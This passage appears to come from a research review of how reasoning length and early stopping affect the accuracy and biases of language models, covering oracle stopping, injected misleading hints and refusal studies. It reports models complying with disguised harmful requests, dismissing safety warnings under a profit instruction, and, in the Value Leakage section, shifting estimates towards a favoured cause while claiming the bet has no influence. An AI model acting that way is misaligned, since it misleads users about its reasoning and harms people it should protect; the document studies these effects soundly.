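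For facts that a model cannot work out from the question, Zhao and colleagues prove that reasoning has a ceiling. Let c be the question, A the correct answer, M the trained model and R its reply. Then

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; M | c)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. The reply cannot reveal more about the answer than the trained model already contains. If training taught a model nothing about someone's birthday, no amount of reasoning will beat a guess among 365 days. In the terms of the drift diffusion model, such a question has no drift. If the model then treats its own guess as evidence, that push is all that moves the total, and confidence grows while accuracy doesn't.

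The ceiling doesn't apply when the answer follows from the question, as in mathematics, or when the model can gather new evidence. On a set of hard research questions, more reasoning with a search tool raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged but raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 points.

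A strong first preference seems to make this bias worse. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) measured how firmly three small models preferred one option before reasoning. The firmer the preference, the more likely the model was to keep it, even when it was wrong. A starting-point bias could explain that result, but the reasoning changed too. When Mistral-7B had a firm preference on common-sense questions, it wrote less, explained its chosen answer more and gave fewer reasons against the alternatives. This looks more like a drift bias, since the preference affected which evidence the model produced. These models were not trained in long reasoning, so current ones may behave differently.

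Newer reasoning models still show a similar pattern on visual tasks. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive picture puzzles and traced failures to a single wrong belief, such as misreading the screen. The belief typically formed in the first steps, and more than four-fifths of the reasoning built on it. Some models worked out the correct solution but then returned to their first belief, often citing details that were not in the picture.

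A wrong answer that forms early in a trace can differ from the answer the model favored before reasoning. In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) examined wrong answers by Qwen2.5-VL-7B to questions about images. Before any reasoning, the correct option had an average probability of 0.285, against 0.268 for the option the model eventually chose. A quarter of the way through, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266, and it stayed ahead until the end. The differences are small, and because the study selected only traces that ended in errors, the wrong option was bound to take the lead at some point. Still, in these traces the first part of the reasoning introduced the error and the rest failed to correct it. A rule that stopped the model after the first quarter would have produced a wrong answer that was not the option it favored before reasoning.

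### When an early answer is a fault

A model may settle on an answer early because the question is easy enough to solve without written steps. It may also rely on a sound prior, giving the answer that is usually right for questions of this kind. Or it may guess and then rationalise, writing an argument for an answer it would have given anyway. In all three cases, the answer stays the same as the reasoning continues.

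Accuracy can distinguish some of these cases. Early answers to easy questions should nearly always be correct, but the unchanged answers on Humanity's Last Exam are wrong too often for most of them to be explained this way. Early answers that come from a sound prior should be correct about as often as the model's confidence implies, even on slow, hard questions.

Changing the question is more informative. Qwen3-8B nearly always gave the wrong answer, "walk", to Jo's car-wash question. An experimenter could ask the same question about someone who only wants to buy a sponge, in which case walking is fine. The three explanations predict different pairs of answers to the two versions.

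| Why the answer formed early | Direct answers to the two versions | After reasoning about washing the car |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Drive to wash the car, walk to buy the sponge | Drive |
| Sound prior | Walk in both cases | Usually drive, once the model notices that the car must be there |
| Rationalised guess | Walk in both cases | Walk, with reasons that ignore the car or explain it away |

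By this test, Qwen3-8B's answer looks like a rationalised guess, because full reasoning rarely corrected it. A model's first answer may be easier to change on other questions, which experimenters can test by altering the reasoning instead of the question. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaced models' reasoning with an ellipsis, and at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so these models mostly didn't need their reasoning to reach an answer. Substituting incorrect reasoning changed more answers, including over half of them for every model on a task about spotting anachronisms.

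An early answer is also weak evidence of the quality of the steps that follow. *Drop the Act* (2026) distinguishes whether a model keeps writing after its answer is available, whether the written steps support the answer, and whether those steps caused it. In one trace from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), the model keeps writing long after its answer is available, but the steps support the answer. Asked to find the fastest of five runners, the model already gives its answer a probability of 0.97 after the first step. It then takes ten more steps to work out the runners' average speeds, all correctly, and names Evelyn. A rule that stopped it after the first step would have produced the same answer but omitted the calculation a reader needs to check it.

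## Measuring what an early stop does to accuracy

Ending a trace early can prevent a model from correcting a mistake or from abandoning a correct answer. Stop-now accuracy is the probability that an answer forced at a given point is correct. Finish accuracy is the probability, judged at the same point, that the answer will be correct if the model reasons to the end. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) calls these the commitment and the verdict, respectively. Stopping raises accuracy only where stop-now accuracy exceeds finish accuracy.

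Zhou and colleagues give the example of two traces that each have a 50% chance of ending with the correct answer. If the model were forced to answer now, it would be right 75% of the time in the first trace and 25% of the time in the second. Stopping would therefore raise accuracy by 25 percentage points in the first and lower it by 25 in the second, but someone who knows only each trace's chance of ending correctly can't tell which one to stop.

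Most of the signals in earlier sections estimate either finish accuracy or stop-now accuracy, but not both. Afzal and colleagues' classifier predicts whether the model will solve the problem, so it estimates finish accuracy. DEER's confidence score is closer to an estimate of stop-now accuracy. A rule meant to raise accuracy needs the difference between the two.

Where tokens have a price, stopping can still be right if the accuracy it loses is worth less than the tokens it saves.

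### Why an exact forecast has no predictable drift

Let Y be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Finish accuracy after t steps, Φ(t), is the average of Y over all the ways the model might continue from there. Suppose Φ(t) is 60%, and the model's next paragraph will contain either a useful check, which raises it to 90%, or a slip, which lowers it to 30%. These two outcomes must be equally likely for their average to be 60%.

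The same holds for any number of possible next paragraphs. Sort all the continuations by their next paragraph, average Y within each group, and then average the groups according to their probabilities. The result is the same as averaging all the continuations at once:

average of Φ(t + 1), given the trace so far = Φ(t)

If an observer could tell that the forecast would fall to 55% on average, the continuations would be correct only 55% of the time, and an exact forecast would already be 55%. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. It can move a long way in one step, but nobody can predict from the trace so far whether it will rise or fall on average.

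This is true whether further reasoning helps or harms. In the trace where stopping gains 25 points, the forecast is already 50% because it includes the harm to come. A steady forecast is therefore not evidence that continuing is harmless. The forecast's whole history doesn't settle the question either, since Zhou and colleagues prove that two traces can have the same finish accuracy at every step even though stopping helps one and hurts the other.

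The proof assumes exact forecasts, which trained classifiers don't produce. Zhou and colleagues trained one classifier to estimate stop-now accuracy and another to estimate finish accuracy, then trained a third network to predict how each estimate would change. It predicted changes in both about equally well. The predictable changes in the finish-accuracy estimate mean that either its classifier made systematic errors or the activations used as input had lost information from earlier in the trace. So when a classifier's forecast falls steadily, the cause may be the classifier rather than the reasoning.

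### Why the gap is what stopping gains

Stop-now accuracy, π(t), can drift. (Drift here means the expected change in accuracy from one step to the next, not the strength of evidence as in the drift diffusion model.) At the end of the trace, the forced answer and the final answer are the same, so π equals Y. Adding up all the expected changes from step t to the end must therefore lead from π(t) to the average of Y, which is Φ(t):

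Φ(t) − π(t) = sum of the expected changes still to come

Suppose stop-now accuracy is 75%, and accuracy is expected to fall 10 points over the next paragraph and another 15 over the rest of the trace. Finish accuracy is then 50%, so stopping now gains 25 points. Over many traces, a rule's effect on accuracy is the average of π − Φ (stop-now accuracy minus finish accuracy) at the points where it stops.

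This sum includes only future changes in accuracy, so a recent fall is not in itself a reason to stop. If a trace's stop-now accuracy has just fallen from 90% to 60% and the model usually recovers from such falls, stopping then would forgo the likely recovery.

### Why accuracy falls among traces that are still running

Papers on long reasoning often plot accuracy against trace length, using only the traces still running at each length. Such a curve can fall even if no answer gets worse, because models tend to finish easy questions early. Suppose ten traces are running after 1,000 tokens, and six would be correct if forced to answer then. If four of those six finish soon afterwards and no answers change, accuracy among the traces still running falls from 60% to 33%.

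| Traces | Correct forced answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten, after 1,000 tokens | 6 | 60% |
| The six that continue, after 1,000 tokens | 2 | 33% |
| The same six, after 2,000 tokens | 3 | 50% |

The curve falls by 10 points, from 60% to 50%. Changed answers in the six traces present at both lengths raise it by 17 points, but the loss of the four traces that finished, all of them correct, lowers it by 27. With the finished traces included, accuracy rises from 60% to 70%.

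This split is exact for any such curve. Zhou and colleagues applied it to small reasoning models on MATH-500 problems, forcing an answer every 512 tokens. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. All rows except the last use MATH-500.

| Model | Curve | Changed answers | Changed membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
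| R1-Distill-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, on OlympiadBench | −4.4 | +7.3 | −11.7 |

The traces still running were improving on average wherever the curve fell. The evidence is weaker with a cap of 16,384 tokens. Between 4,096 tokens and that cap, the curve for R1-Distill-1.5B fell by 28.6 points, and the gain from changed answers was 7.9 points (95% interval −4.4 to +21.8).

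Grouping traces by final length is misleading for a related reason. For the two Qwen-based R1 models, accuracy fell by about 9 points with every additional 512 tokens. Among traces that ended on their own, it fell by only 2.4 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger one. Most of the apparent decline came from traces that hit the cap before the model finished.

### How often continuing loses a correct answer

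An average gain can hide traces in which the model abandons a correct answer. To count these, Zhou and colleagues took every R1-Distill-1.5B trace with a correct forced answer at some check in its first 2,048 tokens, regardless of how the trace ended, and went back to the first such check. This gave 379 points, and they had the model generate four new continuations from each.

The researchers selected only points where stopping immediately gave the correct answer, so stop-now accuracy was 100%. The continuations ended with the correct answer 96.4% of the time, so continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the 379 points, and at least two lost it at 13 points.

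Whether a trace loses a correct early answer depends more on the problem than on chance. In 12 of the 379 cases, the original trace ended with a wrong answer. New continuations from those points kept the correct answer 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the other cases. The researchers also ran eight new traces on each of 367 problems, and ten of those problems produced 40% of the traces that were correct early but wrong at the end.

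An operator cannot use the 3.6 points directly, because identifying them requires an answer key. If the forced answer is wrong, continuing can only help. Of the 2,936 new traces, 100 had a correct answer at some check in the first 2,048 tokens but ended wrong, while 249 had no correct answer by then but ended right. Later reasoning therefore gained about two and a half times as many correct answers as it lost.

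### A misleading hint in the middle of a trace

Zhou and colleagues then tried to make the model abandon correct answers. At 90 of the 379 points, they added text in the model's own voice saying it had made an error and that "the correct answer should be" a particular wrong value. At 60 of these points, the wrong value was the incorrect answer the model had given most often on that problem, and at the other 30 it was the correct number plus one.

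When forced to answer immediately after the hint, the model was right only 32.2% of the time and matched the hint 64.4% of the time. When it continued reasoning, its final answer was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% from the same points without the hint. Stopping right after the hint would therefore have lowered accuracy by about 61 percentage points, but someone who measured only final accuracy would have seen almost no effect from the hint.

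Naming a wrong answer lowered accuracy much more than expressing doubt did. In a second version, the added text told the model that its answer was incorrect and that it should start again, without suggesting another answer, and forced answers were still right 91.7% of the time. Some of the forced answers after the misleading hint may be copies of the last number in the text, a pattern that Garcia found in several Qwen models. The operator receives a wrong answer whether or not it was copied, but the low stop-now accuracy doesn't show that the model had concluded that the hint was right.

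In drift diffusion terms, the hint acted like a shift in the running total that later evidence cancels, not like a constant push. Conditions favoured this recovery because the model could rework the problem from the question, usually solved such problems, and had at least 2,048 tokens left before the cap. The effect of a hint about a fact the model cannot derive might last much longer.

### What perfect stopping would gain

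Zhou and colleagues measured how much accuracy a rule could gain if it always stopped at the right time. They replayed traces set aside for testing, using an oracle with access to the answer key. The oracle stops each trace at the first correct forced answer, or lets it run to the end if there is none.

The oracle raised R1-Distill-1.5B's accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% and R1-Distill-7B's from 77.5% to 80.0%, and it used 39% fewer tokens. These gains of 1.8 and 2.5 points are imprecise because each comes from only two traces, out of 110 for the smaller model and 80 for the larger, that were correct early and wrong at the end. In the larger sample of 2,936 traces, with checks every 512 tokens, the maximum gain for the smaller model appears to be closer to 3.4 points.

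Zhou and colleagues tried 44 real stopping rules and settings on the smaller model's traces, and none raised accuracy while saving tokens. Stopping when two answers in a row agreed lowered accuracy to 65.5%. The comparison checked the traces only every 512 tokens, which is unfair to some published rules that check far more often. It also omitted rules based on confidence, such as DEER, because the researchers had not stored the token probabilities.

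### Why other oracles gain more

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Thinking Past the Answer*. They argue that reasoning models often find the right answer and then lose it, so knowing when to stop would help more than additional reasoning. Their oracle also stops at the first correct forced answer, but it checks after every line break. On GPQA, Qwen3 scored 55.8% with full traces and 77.9% with the oracle. On AIME 2025, the oracle raised its score from 58.3% to 91.7%. Other studies found intermediate gains. In *ThinkBrake* (2025), an oracle that could stop after any sentence gained 8 points on maths and tool use. The oracle in the ten-rule comparison by Nguyen and colleagues gained between 5 and 19 points on factual questions.

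One reason is that a long trace has many chances to count as correct, since a single correct answer anywhere in it is enough. Qwen3's traces averaged 126 lines on GPQA and 373 on AIME. Zhou and colleagues measured this effect in 240 of their own traces. Checks every 1,024 or 512 tokens found five traces that were correct early and wrong at the end. Checks every 256 tokens found seven, because they caught two brief correct answers that the less frequent checks had missed.

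Choosing the stopping point in hindsight inflates the gain from stopping early, even if the researcher knows stop-now accuracy exactly. Suppose this accuracy starts at 50% and moves up or down by 25 points at each step, with equal probability, until it reaches 0% or 100%. Because upward and downward moves are equally likely, no rule that decides without seeing later steps can do better than 50% on average. But if a researcher looks back over each finished trace and picks its highest point, those points average 79%, which is 29 points more than any such rule can achieve.

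Sampling adds more random variation, because researchers estimate stop-now accuracy from a limited number of answers. Suppose a model has a constant 50% chance of answering correctly at each of 20 points in a trace. If a researcher samples 16 answers at every point, the highest measured accuracy among the 20 points will average 73%.

Caldarella and colleagues argue against the idea that early correct answers are lucky guesses. Guessing is easiest on multiple-choice questions, yet the correct answer was lost on 24% of solved free-form questions and 11% of solved multiple-choice ones. This is a fair argument against random guessing, which could hardly explain the result on AIME, where there are 1,000 possible answers. It doesn't rule out that a correct answer appears briefly because the model mentions several candidates and repeats the latest one when forced to answer. The questions also differ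 between the two formats, so difficulty may explain part of the gap.

Some of the losses are real. In one trace from Caldarella and colleagues, a model correctly counts six missing bricks in a picture. It then wrongly decides that two bricks are missing on the right-hand side and changes its answer to five. Most of the losses they classified came from misreading the picture or from faulty logic, and few came from arithmetic.

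Their AIME figures also need caution because they may come from a very small sample. One trace for each of the test's 30 problems could not produce 58.3%, but all the Qwen3 percentages on AIME fit a sample of 12 traces. In a sample of that size, four traces would have lost a correct answer. The AIME test by Zhou and colleagues is no more informative, because only 12 of their 120 traces had a correct answer early. None of the 12 lost it.

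In both papers, existing rules capture little of the possible gain. When Caldarella and colleagues stopped multimodal models after five identical answers in a row, the traces were about half as long, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%.

### Larger models and other subjects

Zhou and colleagues tested only mathematics and models with up to 8 billion parameters. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests six models with up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 16 traces per question, cut each trace roughly every 256 tokens, and drew 16 answers at every cut. For each trace, they compared accuracy at the best cut with accuracy at the end.

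The average loss from continuing past the best cut varied widely by subject. It was 1.8 points on MATH-500, close to what Zhou and colleagues found, and 4.9 points on AIME. It was 12.4 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and 17.0 on GPQA. The loss was smaller for larger models. Averaged over the four tests, it was 13.4 points for R1-Distill-7B, 9.5 for the 14B version and 8.9 for the 32B version.

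These figures are also partly due to luck. When Guan and colleagues recalculated the overall loss with fewer answers per cut, it grew from 9.03 points with 16 answers to 9.34 with 12, 9.87 with 8 and 11.07 with 4. The formula 7.0 + 8.2/√n, where n is the number of answers, closely fits all four values. If the pattern continued, unlimited sampling would leave a loss of about 7 points, part of which would still come from choosing the best cut in hindsight. Luck should matter most where models are often unsure, which may partly explain why the loss is so much larger on GPQA than on MATH-500.

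A less flexible oracle gives a more reliable estimate. Guan and colleagues also chose one token cap for each question and applied it to all 16 traces, so a cap had to work across 256 answers. The best cap for each question raised accuracy from 72.3% to about 76%, compared with about 81% when the oracle chose a separate cut for every trace. An oracle that could choose only between a direct answer and the full trace reached about 73%. Across these subjects, the gain from knowing the right length for each question is probably nearer 4 points than 9. The best caps per question also matched the accuracy of full reasoning with a budget of 35% of the tokens.

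An operator without an answer key can tell whether a model's answer has settled, but not whether it is correct. *VERS* (2026), a paper on steering reasoning models, tested stopping once the answer settled, using 387 questions. It treated an answer as settled when four forced answers in a row agreed, which typically happened after about 540 tokens. Stopping the reasoning there and letting the model write its answer gave 49.4% accuracy, while letting it continue reasoning gave 53.2% and used another 2,388 tokens on average.

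Continuing therefore raised accuracy by 3.9 points here (the rounded accuracies differ by 3.8), whereas it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points in the experiment that began from answers known to be correct. Many of the settled answers were wrong, and on those questions closing the trace lowered accuracy by 7.1 points. Returning the settled answer without letting the model write a new one lowered accuracy by 13.7 points overall. The model evidently did some of the missing reasoning while writing its answer.

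## Default answers in judgement, factual and safety questions

Most of the experiments so far used questions with an answer key. On the factual ones, stopping early sometimes gave worse answers than not reasoning at all. Many other questions have no key, such as whether to refuse a request or how seriously to take a safety report. Researchers can still test for bias on these by altering a detail that shouldn't matter and checking whether the answer changes.

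A starting-point bias should fade as the reasoning trace gets longer, while a drift bias should persist or grow. Telling them apart requires answers at several trace lengths, but many studies compare only answers with and without reasoning.

### Six human biases in seven models

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases known from human psychology. Each scenario has a control version and a version with a detail that sways people, such as an irrelevant number before an estimate. The model picks an option on a scale of 7 or 11 points, and Kraishan sampled each answer ten times. The bias score is

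s = k × (average option with the detail − average option without it) / (number of options − 1)

where k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction people show. A shift of 1.6 options on the 11-point scale, for example, gives a score of 0.16.

| Bias | What people do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Move an estimate towards a number they have just seen | +0.163 |
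| Availability | Judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind | −0.035 |
| Escalation of commitment | Stick with a failing plan because they have invested in it | −0.070 |
| Confirmation | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 |
| Framing | Choose differently when a gain is described as a loss | −0.336 |
| Loss aversion | Weigh losses more heavily than equal gains | −0.586 |

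Anchoring was the only bias that ran in the human direction, and it did so in every model. Four of the others ran the opposite way in every model, but with five scenarios per bias, only the framing reversal is statistically reliable. Some negative scores may not be errors. Kraishan suggests that someone who simply maximises expected value would produce the loss-aversion result. But that person would answer both versions of a scenario alike if they differed only in an irrelevant detail, so if this is right, the two versions differ in something that matters.

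Reasoning did not reduce the biases. Kraishan compared each reasoning model with the same model with thinking off or, for DeepSeek and Qwen, with a related model that doesn't reason. The reasoning models' bias scores were on average 0.031 higher in absolute value, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to +0.074. The non-reasoning models scored around 0.25, so any benefit of reasoning on these scenarios was probably very small. No model's bias reliably fell as it used more reasoning tokens.

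Telling the models to restate every number in the question before answering may have reduced anchoring. When Kraishan added this instruction to the prompt, anchoring fell in all five scenarios, by an average of 0.015. That is about a tenth of the anchoring effect, and the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057).

### Requested and actual thinking length

Kraishan sent all 12,350 requests through OpenRouter, asked for limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 thinking tokens, and recorded how many tokens the reasoning models actually used.

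| Model | Limit 0 | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| Qwen3 (thinking version) | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |

Claude stayed within every limit. GPT-5.1 accepts only effort levels, so OpenRouter converted each limit into one, and the model used about 117 tokens at every positive setting. Nothing enforced the limits on the two open models. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024-token limit in 79% of calls and Qwen3 in 52%. Both also reasoned when the limit was zero, so Kraishan excluded those 1,300 calls.

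The study therefore covers a much narrower range than its settings suggest. Kraishan notes that the trend for GPT-5.1 is a comparison between thinking and not thinking. Claude's trend is nearly the same comparison, because its three positive settings are close together on the logarithmic scale used for the trends (8.8, 9.2 and 9.3, with no thinking at 0). The models also mostly stopped because they had finished, so the results provide little evidence about answers forced halfway through a trace.

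They also don't show whether anchoring is a drift bias or a starting-point bias. The number stays in the prompt, where it could influence every step of the reasoning, as in a drift bias. But a starting-point bias could also look constant if a few hundred tokens were too few to reduce it.

### Defaults that weaken with reasoning

Stereotypes provide a clearer case. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (Luo, Maab and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of questions called BBQ. In one, a grandfather and granddaughter are trying to book a cab on Uber, and the model is asked who was not comfortable using the phone. The correct answer is "Unknown" because the text doesn't include this information.

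Luo and colleagues replaced the reasoning of two small models with a sentence saying that the thinking was finished. On questions like this one, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 26.1% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 78.9% to 63.6% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers widened from 6.6 to 13.1 percentage points for the first model and from 7.9 to 9.2 for the second.

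If those gaps pool all the questions, about 44% of the Qwen-based model's direct answers named the stereotyped person and 30% named the other one. Its main default was to name somebody, and the stereotype only partly determined whom. With reasoning, the shares fell to about 11% and 5%. Stereotyped answers became much rarer, as expected if the bias comes from the starting point, but they made up a larger share of the remaining errors (71%, up from 59%).

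Some of those errors arose during the reasoning. In one trace, R1-Distill-Llama-8B first suggests "Unknown", then makes assumptions about age and technology and ends with the stereotyped answer. Three annotators read 300 traces from the error analysis and found that 85% relied on a stereotype the text didn't support and 74% introduced outside details. Wrong answers also tended to follow longer traces, but the correlation was weak (−0.16 on the ambiguous questions), and difficult questions could cause both the errors and the longer traces.

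Reasoning may also weaken the effect of an instruction that favours one answer. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, So (2026) had eight models review company documents that contained an ambiguous warning. In one document, workplace accidents rise from one to two to four over three quarters, while a safety coordinator notes that the count is still below the escalation threshold. Models accepted such reassurances 6.8 percentage points more often when the prompt made profitability their primary objective.

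In a preliminary follow-up experiment, So varied the reasoning effort of five models. For o4-mini, the effect of the profit instruction was about 20 points at low and default effort and 3 points at high effort. Three models that had resisted the instruction in the main experiment still resisted it at every level. The paper gives no figure for the fifth model, Grok 3 Mini, which had been susceptible.

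The o4-mini result comes from ten trials per cell. If that means ten for each of three documents, 20 points is six answers out of 30 and 3 points is one, so the drop could easily be chance. If it is real, it looks like a starting-point bias. But the traces from the main experiment look more like drift. In over 99% of them, the model acknowledged the risk with or without the profit instruction, but the share in which it used financial reasoning to dismiss the risk rose from 24.2% to 36.1%.

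### Refusing and complying

If a safety-trained model initially refuses anything suspicious and uses its reasoning to identify harmless requests, stopping it early would produce more refusals. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora tested this in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), using 2,500 harmful requests, most of them disguised to get past safety training, and 2,885 harmless requests that look suspicious. They cut each model's reasoning traces at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their natural length and forced a response. Four classifiers judged whether each response was a refusal. The percentages below are for full traces.

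| Model | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests | Effect of more thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | More compliance with both |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | More compliance with both |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | Mostly more compliance with both |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% | 44.9% | More refusals of both |

Stopping early therefore makes the first three models more cautious and gpt-oss-20b less so. Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception when Ri and colleagues counted even small shifts. No model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and thinking mainly changed how willing a model was to comply with requests of either kind.

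The first three models default to refusal early on only in the sense that they refuse more often without thinking than with it. Turning thinking on changed the majority answer for at most 30% of requests, so Qwen3-8B almost certainly complied with more than half of the harmful requests when thinking was off.

Qwen3-8B moved further towards compliance on both harmless and harmful requests, which suggests drift more than a fading starting point. If the model had merely started out too inclined to refuse, the evidence in the request should eventually have outweighed that inclination, and it would have refused fewer harmless requests but still refused the harmful ones. The disguises could partly explain the move towards compliance, since a model that reasons about a cover story may find it more convincing. In gpt-oss-20b, the drift is towards refusal.

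There is also evidence that the model leans strongly towards an answer from the start. Ri and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's activations at the first token of the trace, and it predicted whether the final response would be a refusal with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. They acknowledge that this is not in itself a fault, because some requests are easy to judge immediately.

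They also argue that later thinking rarely changes the decision, since eight responses sampled after cutting the trace at the same point usually agreed, even when only a fifth of the trace was kept. But agreement among forced responses shows only that the model's answer at that point was stable. In the experiment with misleading hints, forced answers were mostly wrong at points where the model, if allowed to continue, went on to answer correctly. The comparison with no thinking is better evidence, because the majority answer was the same with and without thinking for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the kind of request.

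Making the models think past their natural stopping point changed little, but the way a reasoning trace began had a large effect in some models. When Ri and colleagues started Olmo's traces with "Let's think about safety first", compliance with harmful requests fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 21.2% to 49.1%.

### Stopping at a convenient estimate

A model can also favour an answer by choosing when to stop. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would land on the good side half the time. Claude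 Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed there about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time.

In one trace, a bet gives money to a good cause only if Claude Opus 4.6 answers with fewer than 40 million spots. The model first estimates 54 million, then revises this to 52.6, 48 and 41 million while asserting that the bet has no influence. Its final answer is 36 million.

Selective stopping could produce such a bias even if every estimate were fair. If each estimate is equally likely to fall on either side, a model that stops at the first one on the good side, or after three attempts, ends on the good side 87.5% of the time. This resembles a drift diffusion model in which the favoured answer needs less evidence to reach its threshold. Betley and colleagues did find that models tend to reason longer when their first estimate is on the bad side. If selective stopping were the only cause,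 cutting every trace after its first estimate would remove the bias.

The successive estimates within traces suggest that the cause differs between models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's estimates differed from the start depending on which side was good, then developed in similar ways, which looks like a starting-point bias. Claude Opus 4.7's estimates moved towards the good side during the reasoning, which could come from drift, selective stopping or both. The giraffe trace looks more like drift, because unrelated guesses would have gone up as well as down.

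In most of the models, longer traces were associated with less bias. Betley and colleagues warn against concluding from this that reasoning removes bias, since a trace may be long because the early estimates fell on the bad side. Claude models were also less biased at higher reasoning settings, which is more informative because the experimenters chose those settings.

### Defaults that could be either kind

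Cutting traces at several points doesn't always settle the question. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) had three 32-billion-parameter models predict whether people would earn over $50,000, reoffend or default on a credit card. Each record had a copy that differed only in the person's sex or race. The two versions received different answers in 688 of 41,404 pairs without thinking and in 3,576 with it.

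Thinking resolved 620 of the original differences and created 3,508 new ones. The new differences outnumber the resolved ones because nearly all pairs agreed at first. After thinking, the answers differed in 9.9% of the pairs that had differed before and in 8.6% of those that had agreed. Whether a pair's direct answers differ is therefore a very weak predictor of whether its answers will differ after thinking.

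Pan, Daly and colleagues also forced answers at ten points in each trace, and the gap between the two versions grew with depth. This growth could reflect drift bias but doesn't establish it, because they averaged the size of the gap regardless of its direction. Any two traces that diverge will show a growing gap on that measure, even without bias. In the drift diffusion model, for example, the typical distance between two unbiased totals with separate noise grows with the square root of time.

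If thinking consistently biased answers against one group, it should also widen the gap between the groups' overall results. It widened that gap in four of the nine combinations of model and dataset, narrowed it in four and left it about the same in one. Much of the growth may therefore be inconsistency rather than bias against one group, although either way a model treats a person unfairly when its answer about them changes with the entry for sex or race.

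There is less evidence on how an option's position in a list affects the answer. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had models choose between investment portfolios listed under letters and reply with a single token. Moving an option within the list could change how strongly a model preferred it, but the order of preference mostly held, so the choice was affected only when two options were nearly tied. The models all answered without reasoning, so the study does not show whether reasoning would change the effect of position.

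*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when the answer to a question is in one of several documents, the accuracy of reasoning models depends less on where that document comes in the list. The paper suggests that more reasoning tokens reduce position bias, but it compares different models, so their training could equally explain the result.

Familiar visual patterns can also lead models to a default answer. In *Pattern over Pixels*, Nguyen, Chaparro and Mastropaolo (2026) showed five models screenshots of web pages in which one item in a repeated series had a different width or font size. The models had to fill in that item's missing size in the page's code. They gave the default answer of 100%, the size of all the other items, for 70% of the altered widths and 80% of the altered font sizes.

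ChatGPT-5.3 gave the default answer 93.2% of the time when it used no reasoning tokens, 40.8% when it used about 64 and 39.7% when it used about 149. This is a correlation, because the model controlled how long it reasoned and may reason longer when it has already detected something odd. Most of the answers that avoided the default at about 64 tokens were still wrong. At that length, 21.3% of all answers were correct and 38% were wrong in some other way.

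In some traces, the model detects the difference but still gives the default answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 calculates that one card is about 118% of the normal width, which rounds to the correct answer of 120%, but answers 100% to match the other cards. This could be a drift bias, where the pattern of the other cards outweighs the calculated width, or a mapping error like those in the monkey experiments, where the reasoning reaches one answer and the response gives another. If the model had been forced to answer just after the calculation, its answer would probably have been correct.

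## Stopping rules that an overseer can audit

A customer who receives a default answer cannot tell whether the model chose it after weighing the evidence, hit a token cap, or stopped at a convenient moment. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) point out in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* that a wrong answer that more reasoning would have corrected looks like any other answer. An auditor therefore has to establish why the reasoning ended, what the model would have answered then and later, and whether the rule requires as much evidence for one conclusion as for another.

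### What to record at each stop

Dong and colleagues print one reasoning trace that shows how much a final answer leaves out. Qwen3-32B had to work out Allen's age in ten years, given that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. Allen is 99 now, so the answer is 109. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens, and the researchers made it give answers along the way.

| Tokens of reasoning | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
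|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The direct answer is Allen's present age. A rule that stops after two identical answers would end this trace at 128 tokens and return 99. To reconstruct that decision, an auditor would need these records:

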